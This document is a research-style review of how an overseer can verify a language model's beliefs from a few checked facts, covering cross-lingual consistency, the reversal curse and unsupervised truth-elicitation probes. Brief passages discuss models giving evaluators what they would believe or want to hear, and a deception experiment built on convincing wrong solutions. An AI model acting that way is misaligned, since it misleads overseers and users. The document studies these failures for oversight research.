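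One anchor settles its whole component and nothing outside it. We start at the anchor and follow the lines, keeping the truth value along each "same" line and reversing it along each "opposite" line. With c components there are 2^c consistent assignments, so we need c anchors, one in each component. This assumes that no loop of lines leads back to its starting point with the opposite truth value, because then no assignment would be consistent. The two visible blocks of the rank-one table were separate components in this sense.

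Many real links are too weak to count as lines. A compound that is solid at 50 °C is also solid at 20 °C, but one that is not solid at 50 °C may or may not be solid at 20 °C. A group connected by such one-way links can need several anchors.

The anchors also have to be spread across the components. Two random checks among the six statements fall in different components only 60 percent of the time. Suppose a larger set of beliefs has 20 components of equal size. Twenty checks, one in each component, would settle everything, but random checks often land in a component that already has an anchor. When k components have no anchor, each check has a k in 20 chance of landing in one of them, so reaching one takes 20/k checks on average. The average total is 20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20), or about 72 checks, including 20 for the last component alone. Smaller components take longer to find. One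 that contains 1 percent of the statements takes 100 random checks on average.

### Links in logic and links in the model

These lines show which statements follow from which in the world, but a model's answers may not follow the same links. Suppose a model affirms statement 1 but doesn't name Tom Cruise when asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's children. Its answers are then as if there were no line between statements 1 and 2, which leaves three components instead of two.

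The overseer may not need another anchor for this. Once the overseer has verified statement 1, they know that statement 2 is true whatever the model believes, so they can ask the model about statement 2 and check its answer. Without asking, they can't assume that a model that is right about one statement is right about the other. An extra anchor is necessary only when the overseer doesn't know the logical link between the statements or was relying on a regularity in the model's errors, as with the model that never carries.

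### One fact in several languages

A sentence and its translation have the same truth value, so translation is a simple way to test whether a model's linked beliefs are consistent. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, asked four models open-ended questions in six languages, 20 times each, and used Jensen–Shannon distance to compare how often each answer came up. The distance is 0 when each answer is equally common in both languages and, on its usual scale, 1 when no answer appears in both. The average ranged from 0.126 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.282 for Bulgarian and Korean. An average of 0.282 could mean that the answers have no overlap on 28 percent of the questions and match perfectly on the rest, or that they differ moderately on most questions.

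Some of these differences are not errors. The distance was 0.125 for capitals but 0.405 for occupations, and many people have had more than one occupation. A model that calls Chekhov a writer in one language and a doctor in another is right both times. When Manev told Gemma 3 12B, in English, to answer from the perspective of someone from the target culture, its answers usually moved towards the ones it gave in that culture's language. The model could often produce either answer, and the language of the question affected which one it gave.

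Questions with a single right answer still produce a lot of disagreement between languages. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, put 383 obscure questions to GLM-4.5-Air in 12 languages. The model was right in all 12 languages on 9 questions, wrong in all 12 on 172, and right in only some on the other 202. Chance could produce a similar pattern, so these counts alone don't show that the model stores its knowledge separately for each language. A model that was right 80 percent of the time in every language, with errors independent between languages, would get all 12 right on only 7 percent of questions.

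Piratla, Jain and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (2025) that chance explains most of the gap between languages. They asked five models each question ten times in each language. One question, based on a Hindi article, asked when the organization Kreeda Bharti was established. Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gave the right year, 1992, in Hindi. Its answers in other languages varied widely but centred on about the same year. They estimate that 90 percent of cases in one set of questions and 95 percent in another are like this, with no real barrier between the languages. If so, an overseer could restore most of the links by asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer. The 90 percent figure may be too high, though, because they pooled the answers from all eleven other languages before comparing them with the original language, which could hide a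 different answer in a single language.

The links between languages also seem to be getting stronger. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models by how often they could answer in other languages what they could answer in the source language. They found clear progress over time and consider two of their three benchmarks nearly solved in this respect. Size helped less. On the third benchmark, which asks about facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, the GPT-OSS model with 120 billion parameters knew more facts than the one with 20 billion, but both answered correctly in other languages about 82 percent as often as in the source language.

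Names may be a weak point in the link between a model's beliefs in different languages. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models rarely recall a fact consistently in two languages unless they can match the name of its subject or object between them. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) tested older and smaller models and found less consistency with English for languages that use another script or belong to another family. An overseer could therefore ask the model to translate the names in a question, and treat a failure as an early warning that its answers may differ between languages.

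### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can try to repair missing links by training. In *PolyFact*, Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) built a set of 58,807 multiple-choice factual questions, each in 12 languages, and used it to compare four kinds of training on two 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives percentages for Qwen-2.5. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model had to answer without seeing any options.

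| Training | Right in all 12 languages | Consistently wrong in all 12 | Right without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.7 | 47.7 |
| On the correct answers | 8.7 | 1.5 | 50.5 |
| To match answers across languages (DCO) | 11.8 | 3.0 | 47.1 |
| To follow its English answers (CM-Align) | 6.9 | 1.9 | 53.3 |
| Rewards for correct answers, with a bonus for all 12 (GRPO) | 7.7 | 1.7 | 57.1 |

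Training Qwen-2.5 to match its answers across languages more than doubled the share of facts it got right in all 12 languages, but also nearly doubled the share it got consistently wrong. The gain disappeared when the model had no options to choose from. Rewarding correct answers worked best in that setting but improved consistency less. Even the most effective method left about 85 percent of the facts without a consistent answer in Qwen-2.5. In OLMo-2, which had learned mostly from English text, training on the correct answers raised accuracy by about four percentage points, but the share of facts right in all 12 languages rose only from 1.7 to 1.8 percent.

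An error that spreads to every language does more harm, but it is easier to find, because a verified fact in any language now exposes it in all 12. However, the overseer can no longer spot the error without a verified fact by noticing that two translations get different answers. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes the same difficulty with simple questions about time and space, and reports no effective method for making a model both self-consistent and faithful to reality.

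### Different tasks that need the same information

In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) studied mistakes instead of correct answers. GPT-4o made the same mistakes regardless of the phrasing or language of the question. But its answers were often inconsistent across substantially different tasks that relied on the same information. For example, we could ask a model for the coordinates of two cities, or for the distance between them. If the model used one map for both tasks, a misplaced city would distort both answers in the same way.

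Their finding about language seems to conflict with the PolyFact results, probably in part because GPT-4o is much more capable than a model with 7 billion parameters. The two results are also compatible if Piratla and colleagues are right, since a model can have the same most likely answer in every language and still give other answers more often in some of them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides further support on phrasing. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They made 104 statistical comparisons between questions that closely followed the source text and more natural rewordings, and found no significant difference.

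Translating or rewording a question is therefore a weak way to look for missing links in a strong model, and changing the task is more likely to reveal them. Smolin and Wilder's models did act on a single degree of belief across bets, decisions and probability estimates, but every prompt concerned the same event, so the models never had to derive one fact from another. Small changes in content can matter too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that replacing one word in an everyday reasoning problem could make both people and models noticeably more or less accurate, even when the two versions seemed to require the same understanding of the world.

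Hidden states can help predict which beliefs will survive such changes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, took questions that a model had answered correctly and measured how far its hidden state moved when they altered the phrasing, format, context or language. They then tested the model on a kind of alteration they had left out of the measurement. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 83.8 percent of the time on the questions with more stable hidden states and 66.3 percent on the others. Across the 16 models, stability did not rise steadily with model size.

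### Facts that a model can recall in only one direction

The missing line between statements 1 and 2 is called the reversal curse, after *The Reversal Curse* by Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model produced the right name 96.7 percent of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79 percent of cases, but when given those parents, it could name the child in only 33 percent. The models could reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so they were capable of the inference but did not apply it to what they had learned in training.

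One remedy is to train on each text both forwards and backwards, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. Other methods hide parts of a sentence and train the model to fill them in. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what such methods change inside small models. The hidden states for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, and a linear probe could not distinguish such a pair from certain pairs of different facts. If training never required the model to predict the name that originally came first, accuracy on reversed questions fell to zero. Coda-Forno and colleagues think the model stores the two directions as separate entries. If so, one entry could be wrong while the other is correct.

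The gap is much smaller in recent models. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74 percent when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that models know the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. But the options may let the model answer without using the reverse association. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options, the model can answer by recalling where Oasis first played, which is the direction it learned.

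### Whether reasoning joins the pieces

Models can use the same method without being given options if they reason step by step before answering. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, then rewarded it for reasoning to correct answers about what those facts implied. In one successful attempt to name the person who fitted a description, the model went through remembered names one at a time, recalled each person's description, and rejected those that didn't match. This works only if the model comes up with the right name and recalls its description correctly, so accuracy stayed well below what the model achieved with all the facts in its prompt.

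Reasoning did much better when the answer followed from a chain of facts. For example, a model that has learned separately that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded can recall both facts and conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. The experiment used made-up words instead, so the model couldn't already know the answers. On such questions, reasoning did about as well as putting every fact in the prompt. The skill also carried over to a second set of invented facts that Chaudhry and colleagues had not trained the model to reason about.

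Reasoning can make even a single fact easier to recall. In GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2. In the models with built-in reasoning that Calderon and colleagues tested, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the model had stored but could not recall reliably without it. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes such gains partly to the extra computation and partly to related facts that the model recalls while reasoning, which lead it to the answer. False statements in the reasoning made a wrong answer more likely.

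Reasoning can also link what a model knows in different languages. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that the model averaged 38.4 percent accuracy on facts from single-language Wikipedia pages when it worked in the language of the question, and up to 59.3 percent when it tried to recall the facts in several languages, although some of that gain may come from making more attempts. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a test of Korean facts, also found that reasoning helped mainly by narrowing the gap between languages, and only in models with suitable training. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models usually reason in English, and that forcing them to reason in the language of the question often makes them less accurate.

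So reasoning restores many of the links that are missing from the model's direct answers. This helps with sparse anchoring, because errors in linked answers then tend to occur together. But the links hold only while the model is reasoning, so an overseer who tested it with reasoning on can't assume that it will give the same answers with reasoning off. Reasoning also can't link statements that have no connection in the world.

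### Components that nobody knows about

An overseer who knew all the components could put one anchor in each. In practice the overseer has to guess where they are, perhaps by sorting statements by subject. But two chemical facts may have nothing to do with each other, and the model may store one fact separately for different languages, tasks or directions of recall. If 20 subjects each split completely into 12 languages, there would be 240 groups of answers, and reaching them all would take about 1,450 random checks on average. The overseer can't identify the components from hidden states either, because facts that a model stores in similar ways often have no logical link.

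Turing's method for estimating how many birthdays a model has never read can also estimate what share of statements belong to groups that contain no checked statement. Suppose an overseer checks 100 random statements and finds that 5 of them are not linked to any of the other 99. Then roughly 5 percent of all statements probably belong to such groups. This estimate requires the overseer to know which of the checked statements are linked. An overseer who treats all chemical facts as one group will count too few unlinked statements and underestimate the share.

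Without that knowledge, an overseer can be misled by a good record. Suppose the model's beliefs fall into 20 components of equal size, and the overseer checks 72 random statements and finds the model right every time. There is about a 41 percent chance that at least one component contains none of the checked statements. If the model is wrong about everything in that component, 5 percent of its beliefs are false, but it has the same record as a model with no errors.

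## False systems that satisfy the same constraints

Anchors can still fail to settle the rest of a set of beliefs that meets every condition for sparse anchoring (it has few free choices, its errors show up in many answers, and every group of beliefs is linked to an anchor). This is because there might be a *rival system*, which is a set of answers that satisfies the same links and is true on every anchor but false somewhere else.

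Ten free two-way choices allow 1,024 systems of answers, only one of which is entirely true. An anchor removes every system that contradicts it. If each anchor removes half of the remaining systems, ten anchors leave only one. If each removes 1 percent, it takes about 690. Anchors that agree with every system remove none, no matter how many there are.

An overseer who could check any statement would choose those on which rival systems of belief disagree. But overseers can check only some statements, and the rival systems may agree on nearly all of those.

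### What informed people believe

The false system that is hardest to rule out may be the set of answers that informed people would give. Informed people usually change their minds when someone checks a statement and shows they were wrong, so their answers almost always match the truth on statements people can check.

Until the 1980s, for example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. We now know that a bacterium causes many of them.

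| Statement | Truth | Informed opinion in 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcers can bleed | true | true |
| Antacids relieve the pain | true | true |
| Ulcers often come back after treatment with antacids | true | true |
| Antibiotics can cure many ulcers | true | false |

An overseer in 1975 could easily have checked the first three statements, but only the fourth distinguishes the two systems, and checking it required a clinical trial that hardly anyone thought of running.

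Suppose informed opinion is wrong about one in 1,000 of the statements people can check and one in ten of the statements they can't. An overseer who checks 100 random checkable statements has a 9.5 percent chance of finding one that informed opinion gets wrong, and would need about 2,300 checks for a 90 percent chance. A model that always gave the informed opinion would therefore pass nearly every check. It would also get a tenth of the uncheckable questions wrong, and those are where the overseer most needs its help. Friedl and colleagues' weather model poses the same problem, since it could report either the sunshine or whatever evaluators would believe about it.

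### Labels that predict one another

If anchors can't separate the truth from its rivals, the structure of the model's beliefs might do so by itself. Internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels that fit together, relies on this. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. For a set of claims x₁, x₂ and so on, with true/false labels y₁, y₂ and so on, the score is

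α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other claims with their labels) − number of contradictions

The probability comes from a pretrained model that is given the other labelled claims as examples. The sum is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest, which should happen when all the labels follow one concept that the model has learned. The constant α, initially 50, sets the weight of this sum.

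Suppose there are four claims, which give two different answers to each of two arithmetic problems. The following table uses invented probabilities.

| Labels | Probability of each label given the others | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false (correct) | 0.90 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, false, true (no pattern) | 0.50 | 0 | −138.6 |
| All true | 0.95 | 4 | −14.3 |

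The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. The correct labels score much higher than the ones with no pattern, but "all true" scores highest here because its labels are so predictable that this outweighs the penalty for contradictions. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their method also repairs them directly by choosing the highest-scoring combination of labels that the rules allow.

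The search typically starts by giving eight random claims random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability, repairs any contradictions and recalculates the score. It keeps every change that raises the score, and it keeps a change that lowers the score by d with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and gradually falls. For a drop of 2, this probability is 82 percent at the start and about 21 percent after 1,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape from a poor set of labels.

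The table compares the accuracy of models given this method's labels with that of models given correct labels. The last column shows contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in the hidden states that gives "yes" and "no" opposite probabilities.

| Task | Coherence labels | Correct labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to math problems | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
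| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 79.7 | 80.5 | not tested |

Five people who tried the blog task were right only 60 percent of the time, so the method brought out an ability that human labels could not have taught. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with the company's own human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

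The starting labels had little effect on the outcome. On TruthfulQA, random labels led to about the same average accuracy as correct ones, and entirely wrong labels lowered it only moderately. Starting labels constrain the search less than anchors do, because the search can overwrite them. But the result suggests that the concept the search settles on comes mostly from the model.

This is a disadvantage when the overseer wants a different concept. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems and defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. A few anchors could help here. If a weak poem about the sun is labeled better than a good one about the sea, that is evidence that the overseer doesn't mean ordinary literary quality.

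Some of the method's success may have simpler causes. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, reports nearly the same results from methods that need less computation, such as feeding a model's own predictions back to it as examples. It also reports that even examples with random labels recovered 53 to 93 percent of the performance gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Examples can show a model what the task is even if their labels are wrong.

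They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA revealed some information about the correct labels. It required two answers to the same question to have the same label whenever both were in fact true or both were in fact false. If the model could easily tell that one answer was false, the rule could then determine the labels of the others. When they ran the original program on a set of paired chatbot responses, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent, and an overseer without the correct labels would not know when to stop it.

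Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect such techniques to bring out superhuman knowledge, because some human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong. In an online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, one participant raised a similar doubt about cases where a model knows what people want to hear but believes something else.

### Features that pass the same test as truth

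*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the test used in contrast-consistent search can't single out truth. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe can give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always sum to one and one of them is always zero, so both penalties are zero and the loss is as low as it can be.

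The theorem shows that such a probe exists as a mathematical function, but not that a linear probe can compute the property from real hidden states, or that training would find such a probe. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three models, the largest being Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters.

In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Probes trained without labels had previously separated positive reviews from negative ones. Now they did no better than chance on the reviews, and many of them separated the bananas from the sheds. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes followed Alice. (They may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the last word of the prompt.)

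Another experiment comes closer to a real rival system. The prompt showed Alice correctly identifying the topics of texts, except for companies, which she always answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other topics to decide which end of each probe's direction meant "correct". Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting values, then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on everything else. Any number of anchors about films and animals would have supported these probes, but a few about companies would have revealed their errors.

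Two simpler methods that use no labels mostly stayed accurate in this experiment. Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the hidden states still contained the right answers.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist even if future methods test for more kinds of consistency. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict what people write, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many such representations, and so disagree with the reply that there are only a few and researchers could list them all to pick out the model's own knowledge.

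The number of features may matter less than this disagreement suggests, because twenty anchors that each rule out half of the remaining candidates can reduce about a million candidates to one. It matters more whether people can check any statements on which the model's knowledge differs from the beliefs it attributes to experts.

### Labels from an easier task

The nearest existing test of sparse anchoring uses a method that combines the structure of unlabelled claims with verified labels from an easier task. Canavan and colleagues compared this method with prompting methods, contrast-consistent search, the leading direction of the differences between "yes" and "no" states, combinations of many probes, and a probe trained only on the easy task, which was to say which of two numbers is larger.

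One experiment tested the effect of a salient feature other than truth by giving Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to each math problem and making one of them, chosen at random, stand out.

| What made one solution stand out | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agreed with its answer | fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| It had extra punctuation | stayed within 5 points |
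| It was in the past or future tense | stayed within 2 points |

They also asked whether politicians' claims were factually correct. Almost every method produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy, even though the prompt was clearly about accuracy. Only combinations of several leading directions avoided this, but they failed on a similar test with online comments, where toxicity was the more salient feature.

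An overseer without labels also can't tell whether the training examples are balanced. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods to detect malicious sequences of computer commands, using examples of which 99 or 100 percent were safe. No method that learned from these examples had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained instead on comparing numbers scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On math problems, contrast-consistent search did about as well or better when all its training examples were wrong solutions, but worse when all were correct.

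The last challenge was to recognize questions without a factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions and measured how much of the variation in each method's scores came from the math. That share would be close to 100 percent for a method that gave confident scores on the math and uncertain ones on the politics, and 50 percent for one that treated both alike. It was below 60 percent for every method except those trained on labels for the task itself. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same work, adds that one prompting method came to label all politically liberal answers as correct.

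Adding easy labels sometimes helped, but no combination was reliable across the three challenges. One version trained a probe both to do well on the number comparisons and to have a low contrast-consistent search loss on the hard claims. Another combined at least 128 probes and gave more weight to those that did well on the comparisons.

The success was probably limited because the easy labels did not separate the rival probes. Suppose one probe tracks the truth and another tracks what a professor would say, and both have an AUROC of 0.95 on the number comparisons. In the weighted version, each probe's weight is proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), so both get about 90 times the weight of a probe that guesses. More comparisons would not separate them, because professors know which of two numbers is larger. A label on a math problem that the professor got wrong would count against the second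 probe.

These experiments used models from 2024, required them to classify each claim without step-by-step reasoning, and did not include fine-tuning methods. Stronger models might represent truth more prominently, but they might also represent other people's beliefs more accurately.

### A consistent false rule

Training on enough text might weaken false systems if errors vary while the truth stays the same. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on math problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the mistakes were random, and in others a single false rule produced them all.

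Krestnikov used two measures. *Pair accuracy* is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one particular wrong solution. The *aggregate share* is the probability of the correct solution divided by the total probability of the correct solution and every wrong one that the error process could have produced. If a model only reproduces how often each solution appeared in its training data, its aggregate share is 50 percent.

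| Errors in the training text | Model size | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86 million parameters | 87.4 | 59.0 |
| One false rule | 3.5 million | 47.0 | 47.9 |
| Two false rules | 3.5 million | 79.1 | 47.8 |

Going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy by 32 points and left the aggregate share almost unchanged. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50 percent and can't predict which of two false rules will apply, so it gives each wrong solution 25 percent. The correct solution is then more probable than the wrong one in every pair, but the two wrong solutions together are as probable as the correct one. An earlier version of Krestnikov's study took the jump in pair accuracy as evidence that models prefer the truth because it is easier to compress, a claim Krestnikov has since withdrawn.

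By the stricter measure, the 86-million-parameter model modestly favored correct solutions over random errors. Smaller models showed no such preference on these problems, though some did on a second set. When the errors followed a single false rule, models of every size usually showed no preference for the correct solution. Its share was 48.8 percent with 86 million parameters, and models with up to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results. One exception was a rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem. The correct solution's share against that rule was 55.6 percent, for reasons that are still unclear.

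The same pattern appeared in ordinary text. Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs.

Models usually preferred a false rule when it was more common than the truth in the training text. They preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when it made up 60 percent of the text, and in 90 percent when it made up 80 percent. These models are tiny by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. But if commercial models behave the same way, training will tend to remove careless mistakes and leave errors that most experts share. Comparing different models may also fail to reveal these errors, since the models learned from the same experts.

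### The case for coherence

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why methods based on coherence work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the sum of the log-probabilities that a pretrained model assigns to each answer given the previous ones. With base-2 logarithms, the negative of this sum is the number of bits needed to describe the answers, so the most coherent set has the shortest description.

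They prove that short descriptions generalize. If answers that take B bits to describe are tested against N verified labels, then with probability 1 − δ, their accuracy on all questions differs from their accuracy on the labelled ones by at most

√[(2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N)]

The table below gives this limit in percentage points for δ = 5 percent. Ten bits corresponds to 1,024 equally plausible systems, and 1,000 bits corresponds to 1,000 unrelated yes/no facts.

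| Verified labels | 10 bits | 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 100 | 36 | no guarantee |
| 1,000 | 11 | no guarantee |
| 10,000 | 4 | 32 |

Ten anchors were enough to identify one system out of 1,024 when each anchor ruled out half of those remaining. Ten randomly chosen labels may not be enough, because a false system that is wrong about 10 percent of all questions has a 35 percent chance of agreeing with all ten.

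The theorem assumes that the labels come from a random sample of all the questions, including those nobody can answer, so an overseer who can label only the checkable ones has no guarantee about the rest. The theory also assumes that the order of the answers doesn't affect their total probability, which is only approximately true of language models.

According to a further theorem, the best guarantee comes from measuring coherence with the model whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest available. The theorem holds only for extremely small values of δ, where the guarantee is useful only if the labels far outnumber the bits, so it offers little to an overseer with few anchors. Qiu and colleagues also caution that a method with the best worst-case guarantee may not be the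 best in practice, and they have not compared theirs directly with alternatives.

Qiu and colleagues reply to the objection that coherence could favor a consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. The pretrained model was trained on a vast amount of text, so a theory that contradicts most of that text will have low coherence. This is a good answer to conspiracy theories, but it is much weaker against informed opinion, which can agree with most of what experts write and still be false. They leave open whether the available evidence is enough to single out one system.

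Qiu and colleagues' experiment on deception has a similar gap. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions and deliberately wrong but convincing ones to groups of about five related math questions. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters rated the wrong solutions as more plausible one at a time, but reading solutions together raised the plausibility of the honest ones more. They conclude that being plausible across many related questions amounts to being truthful. But the experiment didn't require the wrong solutions to follow one consistent false theory, so they may have been more like Krestnikov's random errors than errors produced by a single false rule.

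Qiu and colleagues also argue that people have usually recognized mistaken ideologies when new observations contradicted them. An overseer could look for anchors of this kind among experiments whose results experts have not yet seen. If experts predict 10 percent of the results wrongly, 22 experiments give a 90 percent chance of including at least one that informed opinion gets wrong. It would take about 2,300 ordinary checks to reach the same chance.
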